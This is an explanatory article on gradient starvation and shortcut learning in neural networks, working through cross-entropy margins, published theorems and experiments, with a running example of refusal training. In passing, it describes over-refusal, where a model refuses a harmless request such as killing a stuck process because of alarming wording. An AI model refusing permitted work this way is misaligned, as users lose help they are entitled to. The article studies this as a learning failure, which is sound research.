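# Gradient starvation and whether easy proxies crowd out intended behaviour in fine-tuning

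## What do "easy proxy" and "intended behaviour" mean in fine-tuning?

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network learns one feature quickly, which removes the error signal that would have taught it other useful features. It is one proposed explanation of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that seems to recognise cows well but fails when they are not standing on grass.

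The effect matters for language models because developers train them, after pretraining on large amounts of text, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so a model could learn to respond to those words and much less to the harm itself. Even if this happens, gradient starvation may not be the cause.

### Features, loss and margins

A feature is a property of the input that a network can detect and use for its output. Features of a request to a chatbot include its length, whether it contains the word "kill", and whether a helpful reply would lead to someone getting hurt. A label is the correct answer that comes with a training example. The simplest version of the refusal task has two labels, "refuse" and "answer". The network computes a score for each request, positive for refusing and negative for answering, and the logistic function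 converts the score into a probability of refusing.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The training program calculates how much the loss would change if each adjustable weight in the network moved slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

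The margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of the boundary between the two answers. For a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example pulls on the score with strength 1/(1 + eᵐ). The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at 2, and below 0.01 at 5. An example that the network already gets right by a wide margin therefore has almost no further influence on the weights, whichever feature produced that margin.

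### From classifiers to chatbots

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on examples of the desired replies. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as the ordinary next-word objective applied to new texts, with the same cross-entropy loss. The "label" is each successive word, or piece of a word, in the desired reply. For safety training, the texts pair a harmful request with a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most replies in one such dataset, by Bianchi and colleagues, consist of a stock statement of refusal followed by a rationale. Jurafsky and Martin report that Bianchi and colleagues made models substantially less harmful by mixing 500 safety examples into a large instruction dataset. However, 500 examples is a small sample from which to infer a concept as broad as harm.

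To train a reward model, annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the chosen reply the higher score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one reply is the logistic function of its lead in score, so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of 3 means about 95%. The loss is again cross-entropy, so the chosen reply's lead is the margin, and a pair with a wide lead adds almost nothing to the gradient. The data don't record why the annotator chose a reply, so if the better reply was also longer, a preference for length explains the choice equally well as a preference for quality.

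Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Jurafsky and Martin call the reward model a "noisy surrogate" for the true reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that the reward given in training does not determine how the model behaves on other kinds of input. This would be true even if the reward were accurate.

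RLHF is now one method among several. *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026) lists it beside direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers with an automatic check. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) also covers AI judges and written rubrics. All of these methods still use a finite set of prompts, with examples or scores standing in for what the developers want.

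### Four kinds of request

Programmers "kill" a process when they shut down a running program, so "How do I kill a stuck process?" sounds dangerous but is harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite built around requests like this, and it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A request can sound dangerous or not, and be harmful or not, which gives four combinations.

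| Request | Sounds dangerous | Harmful | Rule: refuse if it sounds dangerous | Rule: refuse if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill my business partner?" | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| "How do I kill a stuck process?" | yes | no | refuse | answer |
| "How do I get my grandmother to sign over her house without realising it?" | no | yes | answer | refuse |
| "How do I bake rye bread?" | no | no | answer | answer |

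Harmfulness is the intended feature because it should determine the behaviour. Dangerous wording is the proxy because it accompanies harmfulness in much of the data but doesn't determine the right answer. Kim and Kim make the same distinction by writing a prompt as the sum of a semantic signal and a surface signal, though they present this as a way of reasoning and don't assume that a network stores the two in separate places.

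If the training data contain only requests like the one about the business partner and the one about the bread, both rules in the table give the correct answer every time. They have the same loss, and collecting another million requests of those two kinds would not distinguish them. The usual check on held-out data would not distinguish them either, because a random split of the same collection contains only those two kinds of request.

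Let wording and harm each count as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the refusal score be a × wording + b × harm. Wording and harm agree on every training example, so the margin is always a + b. A model that uses only wording (a = 4, b = 0), one that uses only harm (a = 0, b = 4) and one that uses both equally (a = b = 2) all have a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. For the stuck process the score is a − b, so the first model refuses (+4), the second answers (−4) and the third favours neither (0). Gradient descent from a = b = 0 would raise both weights equally, since their gradients are identical, and would end at the third model, so even a learner with no bias towards wording fails to learn the intended rule from these data.

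Real networks favour some features over others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. An "easy" proxy is one with high availability. Dangerous wording is more available than harm because a list of words is enough to detect most of it, whereas detecting harm requires some account of what the request would bring about. In the two-cell data, both features predict the label perfectly, so predictivity can't explain why a network would favour one over the other.

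Researchers build such datasets on purpose. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) call them "diagonal". For example, if colour and shape always vary together in the training images, the labels fit either one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

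Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, apply the four-cell partition to fine-tuning language models. They start with training data split evenly between examples with both features and examples with neither, then mix in examples with only the proxy, at rates from 0.1% to 50%. Cruz and colleagues use the same partition with a reward model instead of labels.

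In real datasets, the off-diagonal cells, where the proxy and the intended behaviour disagree, are rarely completely empty. Lovering and colleagues cite a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among its training examples with heavy word overlap between the sentences, 90% were labelled "entailment". The other 10% are evidence against the rule that overlap means entailment, but a network can still make little use of them.

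### Use, displacement and starvation

Examples in the two middle rows of the table are conflict examples, meaning that the proxy and the intended feature lead to different answers. Failures on these examples can suggest three claims of increasing strength, which are easy to confuse.

- **Use:** the model's answers depend on the proxy.
- **Displacement:** the model relies less on the intended feature than it would have done if the proxy had not been there to learn.
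- **Starvation:** displacement happened because the proxy, learned early, already gave the right answers and so weakened the training signal for the intended feature.

A model can use a proxy without the proxy displacing the intended feature. The model with a = b = 2, for example, uses both wording and harm. Hermann and colleagues note that when the two features are correlated and neither is perfectly reliable, the statistically optimal classifier gives some weight to both. They therefore count a network's reliance on the shortcut as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the optimal classifier's. Harm may also be too hard to learn from a few hundred refusals, with or without alarming words in them. The model would then follow wording, but not because wording had crowded out harm. To establish displacement, an experimenter has to train the same model on data in which wording and harm are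 unlinked and see whether it then relies more on harm.

Displacement concerns the information a model uses, which is only part of what it represents. After fine-tuning on the inference task, BERT, an early pretrained language model, predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words match. Work reviewed by Lovering and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on BERT's internal representations could recover who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy. The fine-tuned model did not base its decision on this information, although the pretrained model represented it.

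Displacement can happen without starvation. Scimeca and colleagues offer a rival account, in which far more settings of a network's weights rely on simple cues than on complex ones, so training is likely to arrive at a setting that relies on simple cues. Bad labelling is another possible cause. If hurried annotators mark the request about the stuck process as harmful, wording predicts the labels better than harm does, and a network that follows wording has fitted its data correctly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) claims that, during training, examples a network already handles using one feature contribute too little gradient for it to learn the others. Any of these causes could produce a wrong answer about a stuck process, so evidence for starvation has to come from observing or altering the training.

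### What counts as having learned the intended behaviour

To meet the standard, a model must respond correctly to conflict examples from both middle rows. One row isn't enough, because a model that answers every request gets the stuck process example right, and one that refuses every request gets the grandmother's house example right.

A model that answers everything would pass all 250 of Röttger and colleagues' safe prompts, so they added 200 unsafe ones. They made most of these by minimally editing a safe prompt, for example by keeping the word "kill" and changing its object. A model that responds only to the alarming word will treat both versions alike and so get one wrong. But the unsafe prompts keep their dangerous wording, so they don't test the grandmother's row, which covers harmful requests without alarming wording. In other settings too, Lovering and colleagues found it was often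 difficult to generate natural sentences that have the target feature but lack the proxy.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends labelling the same off-diagonal examples, where the two rules conflict, by each cue in turn and checking which set of labels the model's answers match. Averages over all the data can mislead. If the four cells contain equal numbers of examples, a model that follows wording alone matches the harm labels on every example where the rules agree and on none where they conflict, so it scores 50% overall.

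The conflict examples also have to target the suspected proxy. Better results on unfamiliar data can't replace them, because *Think Twice* (2023) reports that even question-answering models trained directly on the unfamiliar datasets relied on biased features more than people do. A model that handles "kill" correctly might still react to "bomb" or to a rude tone, so good results are evidence only against the proxies that the testers thought of.

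Someone also has to decide the labels. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though few people would disagree about how to label a star or a moon. A question about picking a lock has no correct label until a developer has settled a policy on it. "Intended behaviour" means agreement with such a policy in cases where the proxy favours the opposite answer. This standard applies to a model's answers, and meeting it does not establish what the model values.

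## How can learning one feature stop another from being learned?

A short calculation with the refusal score shows how a network can learn little about harm from data that contain plenty of evidence about it.

### One error signal for every feature

The score is again a × wording + b × harm, and the two features always agree in the training data. This time the network registers wording three times as strongly as harm, so wording counts as +3 or −3 and harm as +1 or −1. The margin m is then 3a + b.

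Each example changes a weight by the example's pull, 1/(1 + eᵐ), times the size of the feature the weight acts on, so one step changes a by 3 × pull and b by 1 × pull. The pull is the same for every feature in the example. Once wording has brought an example to a margin of 5, the pull has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067. The example then provides about 75 times less signal for learning about harm than it did at the start, even if the network has learned almost nothing about harm.

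If both weights start at zero, a grows three times as fast as b, and wording supplies nine tenths of the margin. At a margin of 5, wording contributes 4.5 and harm contributes 0.5. In the stuck-process example, where the two disagree, the score is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the model refuses with 98% confidence.

Comparing this with training on harm alone shows whether adding wording reduced b. One unit of time is how long a constant pull of 1 would take to raise b by 1. Without wording, b reaches 5 after about 152 units. With wording, b reaches only 0.73 in the same time, and the total margin is already 7.3. This is displacement, caused here by starvation, because adding wording affected b only by making the pull shrink sooner.

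The shrinking pull slows the growth of both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at three to one. The harm feature ends up with a small weight because the weight on the wording feature grew faster while there was still error to correct.

Networks with hidden layers often learn features one after another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models the training of two-layer networks as alternating between plateaus and sharp drops in the loss, with a new feature learned at each drop. If the first feature leaves many examples wrong, the remaining error can drive the next drop. Starvation can occur when the first drop takes the loss nearly to zero, because little error is left to drive another.

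### Common and rare features

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". In its analysis, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction λ of those examples also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. No training example contains the rare feature without the common one.

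Their Theorem 6.1 limits how confident the network can be about an input that has only the rare feature. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least C. Let L be the log-odds of C, log(C/(1 − C)), which is the score that corresponds to that probability. Then, for the rare feature alone,

confidence ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−λL)).

The proof compares how fast the network learns the two features. An example with both features strengthens both equally. An example with only the common feature strengthens only that feature, and by at least as much, because the example's margin is smaller. The common feature therefore gains at least 1/λ units for each unit the rare feature gains, so the rare feature contributes at most λ times as much to the score. When training stops, the common feature by itself produces a score of L, so the rare feature contributes at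 most λL.

With λ = 0.1 and training stopped at 99.99% confidence, L is 9.21 and λL is 0.92. A score of 0.92 corresponds to a probability of 72%. The bound for other values is:

| Confidence when training stops | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

In the 72% case, the network has learned the rare feature weakly. The proof by Tachet des Combes and colleagues guarantees that the feature's contribution stays positive, so its score is on the correct side of zero, but opposing evidence of more than 0.92 would outweigh it. Their description of the network as unable to classify the feature is therefore too strong.

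Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, even though only a tenth of the examples teach the rare feature. To show this, we can set λ = 0.1, fix the network's output weight at 1 to simplify the equations, and solve them from a start at zero. When confidence on the common feature reaches 99.99%, confidence on the rare feature alone is about 66%, somewhat below the bound. If we delete the common feature from the data and train for the same length of time, confidence on the rare feature reaches about 99.9%, with the same number of examples teaching it.

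The theorem assumes that the two classes are linearly separable (a flat boundary can divide them), that they activate different hidden neurons from the start, and that each feature looks identical wherever it occurs. Real images and sentences don't meet any of these assumptions exactly, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran an experiment on photographs.

In one experiment, researchers altered cat and dog pictures by making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. A standard deep network trained on the altered pictures scored 100% on altered test pictures and 43.2% on untouched ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The training pictures still showed whiskers and outlines, but the network did not successfully use them to classify the untouched pictures.

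The paper concludes that brightness, the most frequent feature, starved all the others. The result is good evidence that the network used brightness, but weaker evidence about why. Brightness is also a very simple feature, so a general preference for simple features would predict the same failure. The network could also have learned something about animal shapes, with a strong response to brightness outweighing a weak response to shape. The paper did not measure the training signal for shape.

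### A formal definition

The later paper *Gradient Starvation* (2020, revised 2021) replaces frequency with a more general notion of strength. Its theory treats a linearised network, whose score changes linearly as the weights move from their starting values. This approximation, called the neural tangent kernel regime, becomes accurate for very wide networks.

In this regime a single matrix describes the network. It has a row for each training example and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that example's score changes with that weight at the start of training. Multiply each row by the example's label, +1 or −1, so that positive numbers mean movement towards the right answer. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, then splits the matrix into perpendicular patterns. For each pattern it gives:

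- a direction in the space of weights, which the paper calls a feature
- a strength s, which measures how much the scores move when the weights move in that direction
- a list of numbers u, one per example, for how much of the feature each example contains.

The network's response z to a feature is the sum, over all examples, of each example's margin times its u for that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing the strength of feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2, that is, if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where the star marks the value at the training optimum.

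For such an optimum to exist, the loss needs weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, cross-entropy on separable data keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. With a penalty coefficient c, the final response to feature j is

zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/c) × the sum over examples of u × pull.

The pull here is the same quantity as before, so every feature's final response depends on the same set of pulls. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margins and shrinks the pulls, so the response to feature 2 then depends on these smaller pulls.

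Theorem 2 proves that strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 in a small case with two classes and two weakly coupled features, where feature 1 is the stronger. Features are coupled when the same examples contain some of both. If each example contains only one of the features, the response to one doesn't depend on the strength of the other.

The paper illustrates the theorem with two training examples. Feature 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in them, and feature 2 has weights of −0.6 and 0.8. The strength of feature 2 stays at 2 while that of feature 1 goes from 2 to 6. With c set to 1, the equation above gives these values:

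| Strength of feature 1 | Pull of the two examples | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 1.46 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.16 and 0.19 | 2.19 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.06 and 0.09 | 3.62 | 0.16 |

Tripling the strength of feature 1 cuts the response to feature 2 by about a quarter. This meets the definition of gradient starvation but falls far short of stopping feature 2 from being learned. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

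The definition also doesn't fully fit the refusal example. The decomposition produces perpendicular features, and two lists of u can't be perpendicular if all their numbers are positive. Wording and harm both predict the label in every example of the two-cell data, so the decomposition can't separate them. It merges them into one feature, made of three parts wording and one part harm. Under the definition, then, wording does not starve harm in this data, even though harm loses nearly all of its signal in the arithmetic on the two weights.

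The choice of loss shows the same difference. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they don't suffer from starvation. In a linearised network with squared error, the responses develop independently, so nothing meets the definition of starvation. But if the refusal score is trained with squared error towards a target of +1 or −1, it stops at a margin of 1, with wording supplying 0.9 and harm 0.1. Without wording, harm would have supplied the whole 1. The hinge loss, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues analyse as an alternative to cross-entropy, has a constant gradient with respect to the score until the margin reaches 1 and none after that, and it gives the same split. Any loss whose gradient vanishes once the answer is right can therefore leave a slower feature only partly learned.

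### The two-moons example

*Gradient Starvation* shows the effect experimentally in an ordinary network, outside the linearised theory. The data are points on a plane in two crescents, one for each class. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents. In the other, a slight shift opens a narrow gap that a straight line can pass through. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units was trained on each version.

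When no line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents and used both coordinates. After the shift, the boundary depended almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, as the network's response to the dominant feature increased and its response to the weaker one decreased. The loss was close to zero, but the boundary ran so near the data points that a small disturbance could push a point across it.

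This is better evidence for starvation than the brightened dogs, because the experimenters changed how much error the easy solution left and recorded the responses during training. Before the shift, any straight boundary left some points on the wrong side, and those points had a strong influence on training until the boundary bent. After the shift, a straight boundary could separate the classes, so those points no longer had that influence. The result still doesn't rule out the rival account, because a network that picks the simplest boundary that fits would also have switched from a curve to a line.

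The researchers then tried the usual remedies. They trained for longer, changed the optimiser, the architecture and the coordinate system, and tried weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and batch normalisation (which rescales the network's internal signals). None of these produced the curved boundary.

### Does starvation slow learning or prevent it?

When wording and harm agree perfectly, the pull never reaches zero, so the harm feature is still learned eventually, but the delay is enormous. In the refusal example, b reaches 5 when the total margin is 50, which takes about 5 × 10²⁰ units of time instead of 152. Similarly, under the bound of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the network's uncertainty about the common feature would have to fall to around 10⁻²⁰ for the rare feature to reach 99% when λ is 0.1. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round such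 small steps away long before that. Training longer helps in principle, but no realistic extension would be enough.

If the proxy is sometimes wrong, the intended feature still gets some signal after the network has learned the proxy. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) works out how much. Let p be the share of training examples in which the two features agree. A network that relies on the proxy alone does best with a score of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 when p is 0.9. At that score, the 90% of examples where the features agree each have a pull of 0.1, and the 10% where they conflict each have a pull of 0.9. The average pull is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 if the network had not learned the proxy.

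In general, the signal falls to 4p(1 − p) of its normal size, which is 36% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.99, and goes to zero as p approaches 1. Half of the remaining signal comes from the conflict examples, however few they are.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on strings of +1s and −1s. The intended feature was the product of one set of positions, and the proxy was the product of a smaller set, which is easier to learn. The networks saw fresh examples at every step. They took longer to learn the intended feature when the proxy was simpler or more predictive, and the time rose sharply once p, the measure of how predictive the proxy was, passed about 0.8. Even a proxy almost as complex as the intended feature caused a delay. But with unlimited data and an imperfect proxy, starvation only delayed learning, and even at p = 0.99 the network eventually fitted the intended feature perfectly.

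Qiu and colleagues found that when they trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many networks learned the intended feature poorly, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Neurons that had learned the proxy mostly kept encoding it, while other neurons later learned the intended feature. They infer that a small network may run out of neurons and never learn the intended feature.

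Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, describe a case where long training fails even though the data includes conflict examples. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another, ten times as large, matched the label's sign in 90% of examples, and the remaining 298 were random noise. The model could have reached zero loss using the perfect input alone, but it relied more on the large, imperfect one. On test data where that input was wrong 90% of the time, accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training set.

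The training loss by then was around 10⁻⁹, so the model had also fitted the hundred or so conflict examples, by memorising their noise. Those examples then produced almost no gradient, so the model could no longer learn the perfect input from them. This probably explains much of the difference from the result of Qiu and colleagues, whose networks never saw the same finite set repeatedly and so had nothing to memorise. A large language model fine-tuned on a few hundred refusals seems closer to the memorising case, because it has ample capacity to fit each exception separately.

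Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the proxy to the solution that training approaches, rather than to starvation. When a linear model can fit all its training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. An input ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth the size, so this solution combines the large input, which is the proxy, with some memorised noise. On this account, the model would rely on the proxy however long it trained, whereas starvation explains why training stalls before reaching its solution.

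The two accounts often predict the same model. In the refusal example, the smallest weights with a margin of 1 are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the same three-to-one ratio that the shrinking pull produces. In that case, we can't distinguish the two accounts by measuring the final weights.

The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't cover the linear case of Puli and colleagues, a simple setting in which training favours a proxy over the intended feature. The theorem requires any two training examples to have almost nothing in common, with the dot product of their inputs far below 1. In the linear case, the dot product is often more than 101 for two examples that share a label and a value of the large input. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that its theory uses simplified settings, and it relies on experiments with ordinary networks for the rest.

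Weight decay does not reliably fix the problem either. Puli and colleagues tried it on a version of their task with 800 inputs. A very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, smaller ones had little effect, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Their explanation is that a tight limit on the size of the weights favours whichever input achieves the most with a small weight, which is the large input. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores instead of large weights.

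### When starvation helps

Starvation also stops networks from learning features that would worsen their performance. Suppose a few requests in a refusal dataset mention Tuesday. A network that already refuses them confidently because they are harmful gets almost no signal to connect Tuesday with refusal. Training therefore favours frequent features over the peculiarities of single examples, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest may help to explain why neural networks generalise well even when they have enough weights to memorise their training data.

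*Gradient Starvation* makes the same point but calls the effect implicit regularisation, meaning protection against overfitting that comes from the training process without any added penalty. It conjectures that failing to learn weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is equally reliable in training and in use. The paper doesn't test this by removing starvation and measuring the resulting overfitting.

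Whether the effect is useful therefore depends on which feature the network learns fastest. The paper borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, which leaves no training signal for learning chess. The arrows are correct and there's no harm in learning them, but the network can't play a game without them. If the book had no arrows and the network had to learn chess, the same loss of signal would keep it from memorising the page numbers.

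This protection against overfitting also covers only examples that the network already gets right. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the proxy handled 90% of the examples, and starvation kept the model from overfitting on those. The proxy gave the wrong answer on the other 10%, so these conflict examples kept a strong influence on training. The model memorised their noise, although they could have taught it to use the perfect input.

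## Which feature does a network choose when several predict the answer?

The effect of starvation depends on which feature a network learns fastest. This is hard to study in ordinary datasets because nobody knows exactly which features they contain or how reliably each one predicts the answer. Researchers have therefore built artificial datasets in which they control both.

### Simple features against complex ones

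Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature needs only one piece, because all the negative examples lie to the left and all the positive ones to the right. A 5-slab feature needs four, because the two classes alternate across five bands.

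Their main synthetic dataset gives each example 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and any one of them is enough to classify every example correctly. After training, the researchers ran a randomisation test, replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example picked at random. This keeps the feature's usual range but breaks its link with the label. The network depended on the feature if performance falls to chance, and ignored it if performance doesn't change.

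A network's AUC is 1 when its scores separate the classes perfectly and 0.5 when they are no better than chance. Randomising the linear feature cut the AUC to 0.5, but randomising all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the scores. A network with 2,000 hidden units gave the same result with 249 slab features and one linear feature.

When the researchers deleted the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. The slabs were therefore not too hard to learn, and the linear feature had displaced them completely. A claim of displacement needs this comparison to rule out difficulty as the explanation.

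The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to small photographs, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks classified by the digit alone, and randomising the photographs had no effect. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each of the 7-slab features could classify them all. Networks of six different sizes still did not use the slabs and scored about 95% on test data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

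Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a bounded number of training steps, the network makes almost no errors, but its weights on the slab feature have barely moved from their random starting values. This is probably because the two outer bands belong to one class and the middle band to the other. Raising the feature's value favours neither class overall, so the first gradient steps largely cancel.

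The proof uses the hinge loss, so the linear feature could have removed the error before the slab feature received a useful signal, which would be gradient starvation. The randomisation test can't confirm this because it measures the trained network, not the signal during training.

### What an untrained network already represents

Counting straight pieces works for artificial bands but not for properties such as colour and texture. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that they could instead predict which feature a network would use from how easily each one could be decoded before training. They made images of textured, coloured shapes, with ten options for each property, and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read each property from the internal activity of a network with random weights. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by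 shape and then texture.

Next, they trained networks on images in which two properties always varied together, so that either one gave the label. After training on colour and shape, colour was much easier to decode than shape. After training on shape and texture, shape was easier to decode than texture. In both cases, the same property had been easier to decode in the untrained network. In some layers, the less decodable property became harder to decode than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

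Decoding shows what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested behaviour on a simpler task. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature depended on a nonlinear combination of bits in the second half. They kept the hard feature right 90% of the time and varied the reliability of the easy one. They then measured the network's reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature was right only 80% of the time.

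Networks often retain part of the feature they don't use. The image networks still represented properties irrelevant to their task at above-chance levels. In the task with ones and zeros, decoders could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, but they could recover single bits from that half of the string with about 80% accuracy even when the feature was useless. The network had kept information about the bits without combining them into the feature, so later training would have to build the feature as well as connect it to the output. BERT was in a better position because its representations already contained the relation between the lawyer and the judge.

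### Separating reliability from ease

A linear feature and a slab feature differ in kind, so it is hard to say how much easier one is than the other. Hermann and colleagues made availability something an experimenter can set. For each example, they drew two hidden values, one for the intended, or core, feature and one for the shortcut. Each value came from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its value matches the label, so a μ of 1.28 gives 90% and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.

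They then multiply each value by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and add the two results. Amplification makes a feature larger in the input without making it more reliable. A second control, nesting, passes a feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, which makes it harder to recover.

The trained network's reliance on the shortcut is measured on 900 combinations of the two values. Reliance is the network's agreement with a rule that uses only the shortcut, minus its agreement with a rule that uses only the core feature. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best linear classifier, and it can range from −1 to +1.

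When the two features were equally predictive, eight-layer networks relied too much on the more amplified one. With 64-fold amplification, they relied more on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time than on a core feature that was right 90% of the time. The bias grew with more layers. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Size in an image had the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two values. A standard image network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if that colour was the less reliable predictor.

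In their theory of very wide two-layer networks, linear networks have no bias. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are biased towards the more amplified feature if it also has the larger product of amplification and μ. By this formula, a shortcut with 85% predictivity needs only about 1.2 times the amplification of a core feature with 90% to be favoured. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure the paper uses. The proof also replaces the true ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation.

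Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in the theory of *Gradient Starvation* mixes predictivity with availability. The objection is partly right, because strength combines how many examples a feature helps to classify with how large the feature is. In a linear model, a feature of size 1 that occurs in 100 examples and a feature of size 10 that occurs in one example both have a strength of 10, if they overlap with nothing else. But strength doesn't depend on how often a feature points to the wrong label, because reversing an example's label only changes the sign of a row in the matrix, which leaves every strength unchanged.

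They also trained their networks with squared error, which rules out starvation in the formal sense, at least in the linearised theory. A network can therefore rely too much on an available feature without starvation occurring.

### The smallest weights that fit

Feature size is also central to the account of Puli and colleagues, in which a linear model approaches the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every example a margin of at least 1.

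In the task with 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, a weight of 1 on the perfect input gives every example a margin of 1 and adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 on it adds only 0.01. That weight gives about 900 examples a margin of +1 and the 100 or so conflict examples a margin of −1, so the other inputs must add 2 to each conflict example's margin to bring it up to 1.

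The 298 noise inputs can correct the conflict examples because each example has its own noise pattern. Suppose we multiply each conflict example's pattern by its label, add the results, and set the noise weights to a multiple of that sum. Each conflict example then matches its own pattern in the sum, and this match grows in proportion to d, the number of noise inputs. The other examples match the sum only by chance, and those matches grow with the square root of d. If d is large enough, the noise weights correct the conflict examples and have little effect on the rest.

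For k conflict examples, this memorisation adds a penalty of about 4k/d. With 10 conflict examples and 3,000 noise inputs, that is 0.013. Even allowing for chance matches, using the shortcut and the noise together incurs a far smaller penalty than using the perfect input.

Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the shortcut contributes more to the final score than the perfect input does, under three conditions. Conflict examples must make up less than a tenth of the data, there must be enough inputs relative to the number of conflict examples, and the shortcut must be large enough. The model doesn't need more inputs than examples, so even a model too small to fit arbitrary labels can rely on the shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut in this way does no better than chance on new examples where the shortcut is wrong.

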